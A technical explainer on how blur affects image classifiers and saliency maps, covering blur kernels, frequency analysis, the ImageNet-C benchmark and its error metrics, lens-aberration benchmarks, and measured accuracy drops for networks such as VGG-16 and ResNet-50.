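# Blur, image classifiers and saliency maps: how blur changes accuracy and explanations

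## What blur does to an image, and what a saliency map is

Blur is a loss of sharpness that occurs when light from one point of a scene spreads over several neighbouring pixels. It happens when the lens is out of focus or when the camera or subject moves during the exposure, and people also add it with software to smooth away noise or hide a face. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of the photograph counted towards that label. Classifiers make more mistakes on blurred photographs, and their saliency maps can shift from the object to something else in the picture, even though the object is still there.

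### Blur as a weighted average

Software blurs an image by replacing every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights sit in a small grid, the blur kernel, which slides across the image and stays the same at every position. This operation is a convolution. For an image I and a kernel g,

blurred(x, y) = Σ g(i, j) · I(x − i, y − j),

where the sum runs over every offset (i, j) that the kernel covers. The weights add up to one, which keeps the overall brightness where it was. In a patch of flat grey with value a, the output is a times the sum of the weights, as MIT's *Blur Filters*, a textbook chapter, works out, so weights that summed to two would double the brightness.

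Blurring a black image that has a single white pixel produces a copy of the blur kernel where the white pixel was. MIT CSAIL's *Neighborhood operations and convolution* recommends this as a quick way to see any kernel when debugging. Similarly, a distant street lamp in a night photograph appears as a small blob, which is the camera's own kernel, called the point spread function in optics.

The simplest kernel is the box, a square of equal weights. A 3 × 3 box gives each of its nine pixels a weight of 1/9. A disc kernel has equal weights inside a circle and zeros outside. It models defocus, because a point that is out of focus forms an image of the lens opening, which gets larger as the point moves away from the plane of focus. The kernel for motion in a straight line is a line one pixel wide. A horizontal line of length 8 averages eight pixels in a row, with a weight of 1/8 each, and does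 not blur vertically. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, used discs with radii from 2 to 8 pixels, lines of 4 and 8 pixels, and, to imitate a shaky hand, 100 random curved paths on a 17 × 17 grid.

Most experiments on blur include the Gaussian kernel. Its weights fall off smoothly with the distance d from the centre, in proportion to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ (sigma), in pixels, sets the width. A 3 × 3 approximation has weights of 4/16 in the middle, 2/16 at each side and 1/16 at each corner. At a distance of 3σ, the weight is about 1% of the central one, so programs usually cut the kernel off there and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. With this cutoff, σ = 4 needs a 25 × 25 grid.

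Gaussian blur occurs in nature, and *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) gives air turbulence and the finite size of a sensor's sampling pulse as causes. But experiments probably use it more for convenience, since one number describes it and every image library has it. In *Gaussian Blur and Relative Edge Response*, Bergstrom, Conran and Messinger (2023) simulated lens kernels, fitted the nearest Gaussian to each, and found that the lens kernel and its Gaussian left edges with different sharpness. Results for Gaussian blur therefore apply only roughly to real lenses. A disc-shaped blur of radius r spreads light about as far as a Gaussian with σ = r/2.

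Software blur also differs from optical blur when it averages stored pixel values directly. In a camera, light mixes before the camera stores its brightness on a curved scale (gamma encoding). Averaging the stored values instead makes the transition between a bright and a dark region too dark. MIT CSAIL calls this a common mistake, visible mainly with strong blur and bright highlights.

### Fine detail goes first

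Averaging weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. MIT CSAIL's *Linearity, Fourier, Aliasing and deblurring* shows why with a two-pixel image, where each pixel's new value is 0.8 times its old value plus 0.2 times its neighbour's. Two equal pixels stay the same, but pixels of +1 and −1 become +0.6 and −0.6, which reduces the contrast between them by 40%.

A photograph behaves in the same way with many more patterns. Any image is a sum of waves, stripes of light and dark at different spacings and angles, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. Convolution multiplies every wave by its own fixed factor and never turns one spacing into another. The full set of factors is the kernel's frequency response. For a Gaussian it is

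H(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²),

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel, or one divided by the number of pixels after which the stripes repeat. (Textbooks that use w = 2πf write the same thing as exp(−σ²w²/2).) With σ = 4 and stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, the exponent is −2π² · 16/256, or about −1.23, and the stripes keep 29% of their contrast. Halving the spacing to 8 pixels makes the exponent four times as large, and less than 1% is left.

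| Stripes repeat every | Contrast kept at σ = 2 | at σ = 4 | at σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 98% | 93% | 73% |
| 32 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% |
| 16 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 8 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The loss of contrast depends only on the ratio of σ to the spacing, so the same percentages recur along the diagonals. Contrast falls to half at a spacing of about 5.3σ, or 21 pixels for σ = 4. In a photograph a couple of hundred pixels wide, fur, whiskers and lettering are mostly finer than that, while an animal's rough outline and main patches of colour are coarser. Blur also turns edges into ramps without moving them. A perfect step from black to white, once blurred, rises by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) of its height per pixel, which is about a tenth for σ = 4. Bergstrom and colleagues derived this formula and found that it fits measured edges well once σ exceeds about one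 pixel.

A box kernel can weaken a coarse pattern more than a fine one. A 3 × 3 box completely removes stripes that repeat every three pixels, but leaves stripes that repeat every two pixels with a third of their contrast, and swaps their light and dark. A Gaussian has no such reversals, so a larger σ always reduces the contrast of every pattern more.

Two Gaussian blurs in a row are equivalent to a single Gaussian blur with σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Photographs already have some blur before an experimenter adds more. If the lens contributed a blur of σ = 1 and the experimenter adds σ = 4, the total is about 4.1, so the lens blur makes little difference. If the experimenter adds only σ = 1, the total is about 1.4, and the lens blur makes up half of the variance.

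### One kernel or many, and why σ needs an image size

The arithmetic so far assumes uniform blur, with the same kernel at every point of the image. Real blur often varies across the image. Defocus depends on depth, so a near face and a far hillside in the same picture have different kernels. A camera that rotates in the hand smears the corners more than the centre, and many lenses are softer towards the edge of the frame. Over a small enough patch the kernel is nearly constant, so the formulas hold there. Vasiljevic and colleagues kept to uniform blur to make the analysis easier.

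The distinction matters for saliency maps because a soft background in a portrait shows where the subject is. Uniform blur doesn't provide this cue, since the same filter acts on both the object and the background, though the object may lose more fine detail if it had more to begin with.

A value of σ is also incomplete without the size of the image, because σ is measured in pixels and resizing an image rescales its blur by the same ratio. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is blurred with σ = 4 and then shrunk to 224 pixels wide for a classifier, σ falls to 0.22 pixels, far too little to notice. Applying σ = 4 after shrinking instead blurs away fur and lettering. On an image 32 pixels wide, σ = 4 is an eighth of the width, and little remains except a few patches of colour.

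Vasiljevic and colleagues resized every photograph to a fixed scale of 384 pixels before blurring, so that a given kernel produced the same amount of blur in each. They then fed the network versions at scales of 128, 256 and 512 pixels, which made a nominal σ of 4 pixels about 1.3, 2.7 or 5.3 pixels in the network's input. Comparing σ values between papers requires this conversion, which is impossible if a paper doesn't state the order of blurring and resizing.

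Blur is easier to compare across images when it is expressed as an equivalent reduction in image size. *Uniform Resampling vs. Image Blur* (2025) derives that a Gaussian blur removes about as much detail as shrinking the image by a factor of 1.91σ, and reports a similar factor, roughly 2σ, from measurements on photographs. The derived factor depends on where one cuts off the Gaussian's tail, so it is a rule of thumb. By that rule, a blur of σ = 4 on a 224-pixel image leaves about as much detail as a thumbnail 29 pixels wide.

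Vision scientists measure how fine a pattern is in cycles per image, the number of times it repeats across the picture. In *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, filters removed everything finer than a cut-off between 8 and 32 cycles per image, and natural textures became harder to tell from noise as the blur increased. A blur of σ = 4 pixels halves contrast at about 10 cycles per image when the image is 224 pixels wide, and at 1.5 cycles per image when it is 32 pixels wide.

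### Classifiers and the pictures they learn from

A convolutional neural network, the type of classifier in most studies of blur, uses the same sliding-kernel operation, but training sets the weights in its kernels, and many of them end up picking out edges, colours or textures. The grid of responses from one kernel is a feature map, with high values where the kernel's pattern occurs in the image. Each layer takes the previous layer's feature maps as input, so later maps, which are coarser, correspond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as an eye or a wheel. The last layer turns the final maps into one score per class, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Vision transformers, a newer design, divide the image into patches and combine information across them, and can also output class probabilities.

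A training algorithm feeds labelled images to the network and adjusts the network's weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct label. Researchers then measure accuracy on images not used in training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is the most probable, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five most probable. Vasiljevic and colleagues show one photograph whose correct class drops from first to sixth under a disc blur of radius 8, so the blurred image counts as an error by both measures.

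Most of the images used in the studies come from four collections. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them similar, such as breeds of dog. ImageNette is a subset of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each image only 32 × 32 pixels. COCO contains everyday scenes with several objects in each. Annotators traced the objects' outlines and wrote captions for the images.

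ImageNet's photographs are sharper than what a robot or a security camera records. They come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Vasiljevic and colleagues point out that people leave out their blurred shots when they choose what to upload. A network trained on ImageNet therefore learns from few blurred images. Its published accuracy is measured on a held-back part of the same collection, so it is a poor guide to performance on bad photographs.

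### What a saliency map adds

Class probabilities give the network's answer but don't show which part of the picture led to it. A saliency map partly shows this by colouring the regions that counted most towards a chosen class. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes the map from the network's late feature maps. People use such maps mainly to check an answer. The label "fish" looks well founded if the bright region covers the fish, but there is reason to doubt it if the region covers the water, even when the label is right. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) gives the example of a photograph with a man and a fish. On the sharp image, the map marks the fish. After a blur of σ = 16, the network's label is still "fish", but the map marks the man or the background, so a user who relies on it may reject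 a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues accept that the second map represents what was important to the network's answer on the blurred image, but they object that it no longer helps the user.

### How far "non-semantic" holds

Blur is usually called a non-semantic change because it alters the pixels but not the correct label. A photo of a fish keeps the label "fish" at any blur strength σ, because the label describes what was in front of the camera. This makes blur a convenient test, since a change in the classifier's answer or the saliency map after blurring cannot be due to a change of subject.

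Blur can remove the evidence for a label from an image even when the label is still true of the scene. In exact arithmetic, a Gaussian blur would never do this. Its frequency response gets very small but never reaches zero, so one could divide each wave by its factor and recover the sharp image. Real images, however, contain noise, some of which enters after the blur. Where the factor is 0.01, the division restores the signal but multiplies that noise by 100. Rounding the brightness values for storage loses more detail. Suppose a patch of fur varies by 25 of the 256 brightness levels, in a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels. After a blur of σ = 4, it varies by about 0.2 of a level, and rounding to whole levels erases almost all of it. *Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging* (2026) describes this loss in general terms, using a threshold ε. As σ increases, more waves fall below the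 threshold and less of the image can be recovered.

Whether a label can still be recovered after blurring depends on σ, the object's size in the image and how fine the label is. Studies of human vision account for size by stating blur in cycles per object, as *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time* does for letters and faces. Blur with σ = 4 halves contrast at about nine cycles across an animal 200 pixels wide, but at about two cycles across one 40 pixels wide. A dog can be identified by its coarse shape, but the coat details that separate one breed from another may be among the first to be lost.

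*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) tested people on a hard task, naming dog breeds in blurred photographs. Fifteen participants, recruited online, studied sharp examples of ten breeds and then tried to name the breed in other ImageNet photographs under Gaussian blur with σ from 2 to 10. Each photograph appeared first at its strongest blur and then in steadily sharper versions until the participant got it right, so nobody could answer from memory of the sharp picture. Participants averaged about 93% on sharp photographs. Their accuracy fell as the blur grew but stayed above that of the networks in the same test.

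When people can still name the breed in a blurred image, the information must be there, so a network's mistake can't be blamed on the blur having destroyed it. Failure is less conclusive, because the information may be gone or may remain in a form that human eyes don't pick up. The level of blur at which people start to fail is therefore a cautious estimate of where "non-semantic" stops being a useful description. That level is probably much lower for telling ten breeds of dog apart than for telling a dog from a bus.

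## How robustness to blur is measured

Two networks' results on blurred images are comparable only if both were tested with the same blur at the same strength. Early studies, such as those by Vasiljevic and colleagues and by Dodge and Karam, each chose their own blur kernels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) published ImageNet-C, a fixed set of corrupted photographs, so that researchers could all run the same test and could not pick the corruptions that suited their own methods.

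### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C contains copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, damaged by 15 types of corruption. Three types are noise and four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom). The other eight imitate weather and lighting, such as snow and fog, or digital damage, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions, 20 of them blurred, for a total of 3.75 million images.

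Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a network trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning methods, one for each category. The extra blur is Gaussian, so the kernel used in most blur experiments doesn't count towards the main ImageNet-C score.

The strength of each blur is in the code. YAMLE, a Python package that includes an adaptation of the authors' code, has these values for ImageNet photographs:

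| Severity | Defocus: disc radius | Motion: line length, σ along the line | Glass: σ, largest shift, rounds | Zoom: largest enlargement (about) | Gaussian (extra set): σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 21, 3 | 0.7, 1, 2 | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 31, 5 | 0.9, 2, 1 | 15% | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 31, 8 | 1.0, 2, 3 | 20% | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 31, 12 | 1.1, 3, 2 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 41, 15 | 1.5, 4, 2 | 30% | 6 |

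Lengths are in pixels of the network's input and need no conversion, since *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, another package of the same functions on PyPI, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. YAMLE's developers rewrote the motion blur, so their line kernels may differ somewhat from the originals.

Defocus, motion and Gaussian blur are uniform across an image. The angle of the motion blur is random but the same throughout an image. Glass blur varies across the image. The code applies a slight Gaussian blur, swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour, and blurs again, so neighbouring pixels move in different directions. Zoom blur averages the photograph with a series of enlarged copies, which leaves the centre fairly sharp and smears the edges outwards.

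Defocus blur ranges from the equivalent of a Gaussian blur with about σ = 1.5 at the lowest severity to σ = 5 at the highest, which leaves roughly as much detail as a thumbnail 23 pixels wide.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier f is right, averaged over corruptions:

corruption robustness = E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

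Here x is an image, y is its correct label, c is one corruption from the set C, and E stands for the average. Ideally, each corruption would be weighted by how often it occurs in real life. The benchmark's overall score weights all 15 types equally, though phone photos probably have slight motion blur far more often than they are taken through frosted glass.

Much of the research on robustness is about adversarial examples, images that someone has altered in order to fool a particular network. There the measure is a minimum instead of an average:

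adversarial robustness = min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where δ is the change to the pixels and b is a small limit on its size. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly under nine of ten blurs. Its average is 90%, but in the worst case it fails. The average is the more useful number for a camera that is sometimes out of focus, since nobody is choosing the blur to cause an error. It also requires no access to the network's internals, only the ability to submit images and read the labels. But a good average is no protection if somebody can choose the blur, for instance by smearing the lens.

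### Corruption error

The usual scores are based on top-1 errors rather than accuracy. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors on each corruption by those of a reference network. They chose AlexNet, from 2012. For one corruption, with the sums over severities s from 1 to 5,

CE = Σ error(model, s) / Σ error(reference, s).

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs. Lower is better, and a network that makes more errors than AlexNet scores above 100%. A second score, relative CE, measures how much a network loses from the corruption by first subtracting its errors on clean images:

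relative CE = Σ [error(model, s) − error(model, clean)] / Σ [error(reference, s) − error(reference, clean)].

The following example uses the actual clean errors of AlexNet and ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, but the errors on blurred images are invented.

| Top-1 error (%) | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 43.5 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 395 |
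| Model | 23.9 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 325 |

The CE is 325/395, or 82%. The relative CE subtracts the clean error at each of the five severities, which leaves 325 − 5 × 23.9 = 205.5 for the model and 395 − 5 × 43.5 = 177.5 for the reference, a ratio of 116%. The model makes fewer errors than the reference at every severity, but blur raises its error rate more, by an average of 41 percentage points compared with 35.5.

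Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%, and they concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. That conclusion seems a little too strong, because relative CE has a ceiling effect. If a blur were so strong that both networks in the example got every image wrong, the model would lose 76.1 points of accuracy and the reference 56.5, and the relative CE would be 135%. The model would look less robust only because its clean accuracy was higher. Relative CE is easier to interpret when the networks being compared have similar clean errors.

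A single CE also combines results from very different severities. In the example, the model makes 67% as many errors as the reference at severity 1 and 95% as many at severity 5. The formula sums the errors before dividing, so the severe levels, where both networks are mostly wrong, count more. For a camera that is only slightly out of focus, the errors at the first two severities are more relevant than the overall CE.

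### Flip probability

CE requires correct labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich also published ImageNet-P, which tests whether a network's answer stays the same under small changes, right or wrong. Each test is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one photograph. In the motion-blur and zoom-blur sequences every frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For m sequences of n frames,

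FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σ over sequences Σ over j from 2 to n of 1[ f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1}) ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten perturbation types is the mean flip rate. A companion measure, the top-5 distance, tracks how much the five most probable classes change order.

Flip probability suits a video system whose labels should not flicker, but it can understate a lasting change. Suppose the label changes once in a 31-frame sequence, at frame 11, and never changes back. That is one flip in 30 steps, or about 3%, although 21 of the 31 frames have a different label from the sharp photograph. For noise, where one frame does not lead to the next, Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare every frame with the clean image. Doing the same for blur would reveal the lasting change.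 A network that gives every image the same label would have a flip probability of zero, so the measure is only informative alongside accuracy.

### How much the score depends on the set-up

The ranking of networks by mCE can depend on the reference network. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" in place of AlexNet, but this is true in general only for ranking networks on a single corruption, where every network's error is divided by the same number. Suppose there are just two corruptions, and an invented network A has errors of 20% on brightness and 70% on blur, while an invented network B has 30% and 58%. If the reference has errors of 40% and 80%, A's mCE is 69% and B's is 74%, so A ranks higher. If the reference gets everything wrong, A's mCE is 45% and B's is 44%, so B does. Errors add more to the mCE on corruptions where the reference has a lower error, so the choice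 of reference partly determines how much blur matters. For the same reason, mCE values with different references shouldn't go in one table.

The mCE can also improve while performance on blur gets worse. If a training method lowers the CE by 20 points on each of the three noise types, raises it by 10 points on each of the four blurs, and leaves the other eight corruptions unchanged, the mCE falls by 1.3 points. According to the dataset's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, some methods help on some corruptions and hurt on others, and readers should check all 15.

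In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) tried to remove noise with a smoothing filter before classification, and ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They attribute this to the filter slightly blurring images that had no noise, which cancelled out the gains on noisy ones. They couldn't have determined from the mCE alone whether the filter had failed on noise or had raised the error on other images.

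A smaller issue is that the ImageNet-C images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every blurred image also has some compression damage. The dataset's instructions recommend these files over blurring images afresh in memory, so that everyone tests on identical pixels. That makes sense for comparing networks, but fresh blurring is probably better for studying blur itself, as long as nobody compares the results with published scores.

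Image size matters more. CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images. It is quick to run and still in use, for example in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025). But the 2018 version of the ImageNet-C paper reports that results on images this small do not predict robustness on larger ones. The severity levels also differ. In YAMLE's code, Gaussian blur for images this small runs from σ = 0.4 to σ = 1, which is equivalent to 2.8 to 7 at 224 pixels. The range for ImageNet is 1 to 6, so severity 1 is almost three times as strong on CIFAR-10-C, relative to the image, as on ImageNet-C.

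### When the training data already contain blur

ImageNet-C tested networks on unfamiliar corruptions when they learned mainly from ImageNet's fairly sharp photographs. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of web images, and *LAION-C* (2025) argues that such collections already contain blur and JPEG damage. Scores on the older benchmarks have come close to their maximum. The models may generalise better, or they may have encountered the test corruptions during training, and the scores don't show which. The rule against training on the test corruptions is also hard to enforce when nobody has inspected the training set. *LAION-C* replaces the old corruptions with six new ones, designed to be unusual even for web-scale data, and compares models with people on them.

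How serious this is depends on the purpose of the test. ImageNet-C can still show whether a model classifies defocused images accurately, and the owner of a cheap camera may not care how the model learned to do so. It is weaker evidence about corruptions that were absent from the model's training. Scores near the maximum also make it hard to tell which of two good models is better, so harder blurs would be useful even for the camera's owner.

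### Real lenses and scene depth

Disc kernels leave out most of the ways real lenses blur an image. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) built a benchmark, OpticsBench, from the physics of lens faults. A perfect lens focuses light from a distant point onto a single spot. In a real lens, parts of the light wave arrive slightly early or late. Müller and colleagues describe these timing errors as a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials, each corresponding to a known type of fault. To get the blur kernel, they calculate the wave across the round lens opening, take its Fourier transform and square the magnitude. They repeat this for red, green and blue because the error depends on the wavelength.

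The benchmark has four groups of kernels: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and defocus combined with spherical aberration. Many of them are lopsided or have coloured fringes. To keep the comparison fair, Müller and colleagues adjusted each kernel until it removed about as much detail as ImageNet-C's disc kernel at the same severity. They measured this by how much contrast each kernel leaves at each level of detail and by its effect on photographic test charts. They then tested 70 networks on a million images.

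Accuracy often differed considerably between the disc and a lens kernel of matching size, and the ranking of the networks changed with the type of kernel. Müller and colleagues conclude that discs are only weak proxies for real optical blur. The kernels were matched only approximately, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from differences in blur strength. The changes in ranking suggest that the kernel's shape and colour also matter, since a slightly stronger blur would mostly lower every network's accuracy.

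OpticsBench still simulates blur, using one kernel per image. Müller and colleagues justify this by treating each 224-pixel image as a small crop from a larger photograph, over which a lens's blur would hardly change. They apply one type of fault at a time, although real lenses mix several, and they expect real blur over a whole image to be weaker than their top severities. They also ignore how blur varies with distance, which is reasonable for a car camera, since everything beyond a few metres has about the same focus, but less reasonable for a close-up of an insect.

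Sayed and Brostow (2020), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, point out that ImageNet-C's motion blur only includes motion in straight lines. They generated 180,000 kernels for training by simulating a camera with momentum, random pushes and occasional jerks, at three levels of shakiness and five exposure lengths. They also note that the ImageNet-C kernels are not centred, so the blur shifts the object as well as smearing it. A shift of a few pixels may not change a classifier's label, but in a comparison of saliency maps it could look like a change in what the network relied on. Sayed and Brostow avoid the shift by moving each kernel's centre of mass to the middle of its grid.

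Even a realistic camera path produces the wrong blur if one kernel is used for the whole scene. When a camera moves sideways, a nearby post blurs much more than a distant hill. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) criticises the older benchmarks for ignoring this and uses a scene's 3D structure to create its corruptions, so blur can vary with distance. Lens simulations have been slower to add depth. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026), a benchmark for software that repairs lens blur, still places every object at infinity and leaves depth to future work.

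On 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, however, results correlated with those on artificial corruptions. A network that does well on ImageNet-C's blurs will probably do fairly well on real ones, but the scores are a poor basis for choosing between two similar networks for a particular camera.

### Measures without labels

All the error scores require labelled photographs and a fixed set of classes. Many current vision models have no fixed classes. They turn an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its content, which other programs use to classify the image or estimate depth. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures, without labels, how far the embedding moves when the image changes.

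They scale every embedding to length 1, so that it is a point on a sphere, and compute the embeddings of an image and of several altered versions, for instance at five strengths of defocus. From these points they calculate three numbers. In each case 0 means that the embedding didn't move, and a larger number means less robustness:

- cosine measure = (1 − the smallest cosine between any two embeddings) / 2
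- Euclidean measure = the largest distance between any two embeddings / 2
- DivergenceRadius = the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

The Euclidean measure is the square root of the cosine measure, so the two rank images identically. Liu and colleagues prefer DivergenceRadius because it satisfies all five of their requirements. The measure must lie between 0 and 1, never fall when altered versions are added, equal 0 when no embedding moves, equal 1 when the embeddings spread evenly in all directions, and stay the same when the space is rotated. The cosine measure fails the requirement about even spreading. For three embeddings at equal angles around a circle, the smallest cosine is −0.5, so the cosine measure is 0.75, while the smallest ball containing them has radius 1. This hardly matters in practice, since Liu and colleagues saw no such extreme spread in their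 experiments.

Liu and colleagues tested whether shifts in embeddings lead to wrong labels, using models from two families, CLIP and DINOv2, and nine kinds of change, including defocus and glass blur. Classification accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as DivergenceRadius rose, and a line fitted on half of the images predicted accuracy well on the other half. Fitting the line requires labelled images, though, so the method works without labels only after calibration. A larger shift also doesn't always mean a larger drop in accuracy. For the CLIP model, defocus moved the embeddings most, but accuracy fell by 9.4 points under glass blur and 8.3 under defocus.

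DivergenceRadius also depends on the range of blur strengths tested. Adding a stronger blur can never lower it, so two values are comparable only if they cover the same strengths. Comparing different models is even riskier, because one model may place all its embeddings closer together than another, and the same radius could then change the label in only one of them.

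## How much accuracy classifiers lose on blurred images

A network can lose a third of its accuracy or almost four fifths of it from the same Gaussian blur, depending only on the size at which it receives the photograph. Vasiljevic and colleagues found this in 2016 with VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet's mostly sharp photographs. Newer networks are much better, but blur still lowers their accuracy, and the published scores for many of the newest ones don't separate blur from other kinds of damage.

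### VGG-16 on blurred photographs

The table gives VGG-16's top-5 accuracy. The blur strengths are for photographs at a scale of 384 pixels, before Vasiljevic and colleagues resized them to one of three scales for the network.

| Blur, set at 384 pixels | Scale 128 | Scale 256 | Scale 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Disc, radius 2 | 74.8% | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Disc, radius 4 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 66.9% |
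| Disc, radius 6 | 61.0% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Disc, radius 8 | 53.3% | 61.0% | 22.5% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 70.7% | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| Camera shake | 58.9% | 69.0% | 44.8% |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 56.3% | 62.4% | 19.8% |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 30.2% | 17.4% | 3.4% |

At scale 256, defocus blur with a disc of radius 2 lowers accuracy by less than three points. Each further step in radius reduces it by more than the one before, and the total loss reaches 30 points at radius 8. A disc of radius r spreads light about as far as a Gaussian with σ = r/2, and blurs matched this way also give fairly similar accuracy here. At every scale, the results for a disc of radius 8 and a Gaussian with σ = 4 are within three points of each other.

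Resizing an image blurred with σ = 4 at 384 pixels changes σ to 2.7 pixels at scale 256, where accuracy is 62.4%, and to 5.3 pixels at scale 512, where accuracy is 19.8%. The network did far worse at 512 even though its input contained at least as much information as at 256, since enlarging a blurred photograph removes none.

A blur of σ = 8 also becomes 5.3 pixels at scale 256. It leaves much less detail than σ = 4, yet accuracy is 17.4%, close to the 19.8% for σ = 4 at scale 512. Disc blurs follow roughly the same pattern, with 61.0% for radius 8 at scale 256 and 66.9% for radius 4 at scale 512. For this network, the width of the blur in input pixels predicts accuracy much better than the amount of detail left in the photograph.

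This pattern does not hold at scale 128. Objects are smaller there than in the training images, which were at scales 256 and 512, and accuracy is poor even on sharp photographs. Scale 128 gives the best of the three results only under the strongest blur, σ = 8, where accuracy is 30.2%.

VGG-16's designers got their best results by running the network at scales 256 and 512 and averaging the two outputs. On sharp photographs, this raises accuracy to 92.2%. On photographs blurred with a disc of radius 8, it gives 51.4%, almost ten points less than scale 256 alone. A setting tuned on sharp photographs can therefore reduce accuracy on blurred ones.

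Vasiljevic and colleagues also tested a ResNet, a newer and deeper design than VGG-16, at scale 256. Its accuracy fell from 92.9% on sharp photographs to 66.1% at radius 8, a drop of 27 points compared with VGG-16's 30.

Blur also made VGG-16's predictions less confident, as measured by entropy, which is higher when a network spreads its probability more widely over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and, in natural logarithms, 6.9 when 1,000 classes get equal shares. At scale 256, average entropy rose from 1.18 on sharp photographs to 2.61 at radius 4 and 3.80 at radius 8. These values correspond to even splits among about 3, 14 and 45 classes. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to low confidence by requesting another photograph.

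They also report the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class little probability. At radius 8 it was 3.87, only slightly above the entropy. A badly overconfident network would have had a much wider gap, so VGG-16's confidence was about right on average. It may still have given some photographs wrong labels with high confidence.

Blur probably harms tasks that require finding an object's outline more than it harms classification. In the same study, a network built on VGG-16 assigned a class to every pixel. The usual score for this task is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. It fell from 70.0% on sharp photographs to 50.0% at radius 4 and 23.1% at radius 8. Within four pixels of a boundary between classes, it fell from 55.5% to 13.2%. At radius 8, this network had lost two thirds of its score and the VGG-16 classifier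 had lost one third, although the two scores are only roughly comparable.

### Blur scores on ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is a harder test than the 2016 study. It counts only the classifier's first guess, and its defocus discs have radii of 3 to 10 pixels in the network's input. From severity 3 onwards, these discs are larger than the largest one in the 2016 study, which had a radius of 5.3 pixels at scale 256.

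ResNet-50 has a corruption error (its errors as a percentage of AlexNet's) of 75% on defocus, 89% on glass blur, 78% on motion blur and 80% on zoom blur, compared with a mean of 76.7% over all corruption types (mCE). Hendrycks and Dietterich also publish AlexNet's average error on each corruption, so these ratios can be converted to accuracy. For defocus, AlexNet's error is 82.0%, so ResNet-50's is 0.75 × 82.0%, or 61.5%, which is an accuracy of 38.5%. The table shows top-1 accuracy for four networks, calculated the same way and averaged over the five severities. The published ratios are whole numbers, so the results may be off by about half a point.

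| Network | Sharp | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| VGG-19 | 72% | 27% | 19% | 29% | 28% |
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 31% | 25% | 32% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 39% | 27% | 39% | 36% |

ResNet-50's average error is about 65% on the four blurs, 74% on the three noise types, and 54% on the eight weather and digital corruptions. These averages depend on how strong the benchmark's designers made each corruption, so they don't show that noise is worse than blur in general.

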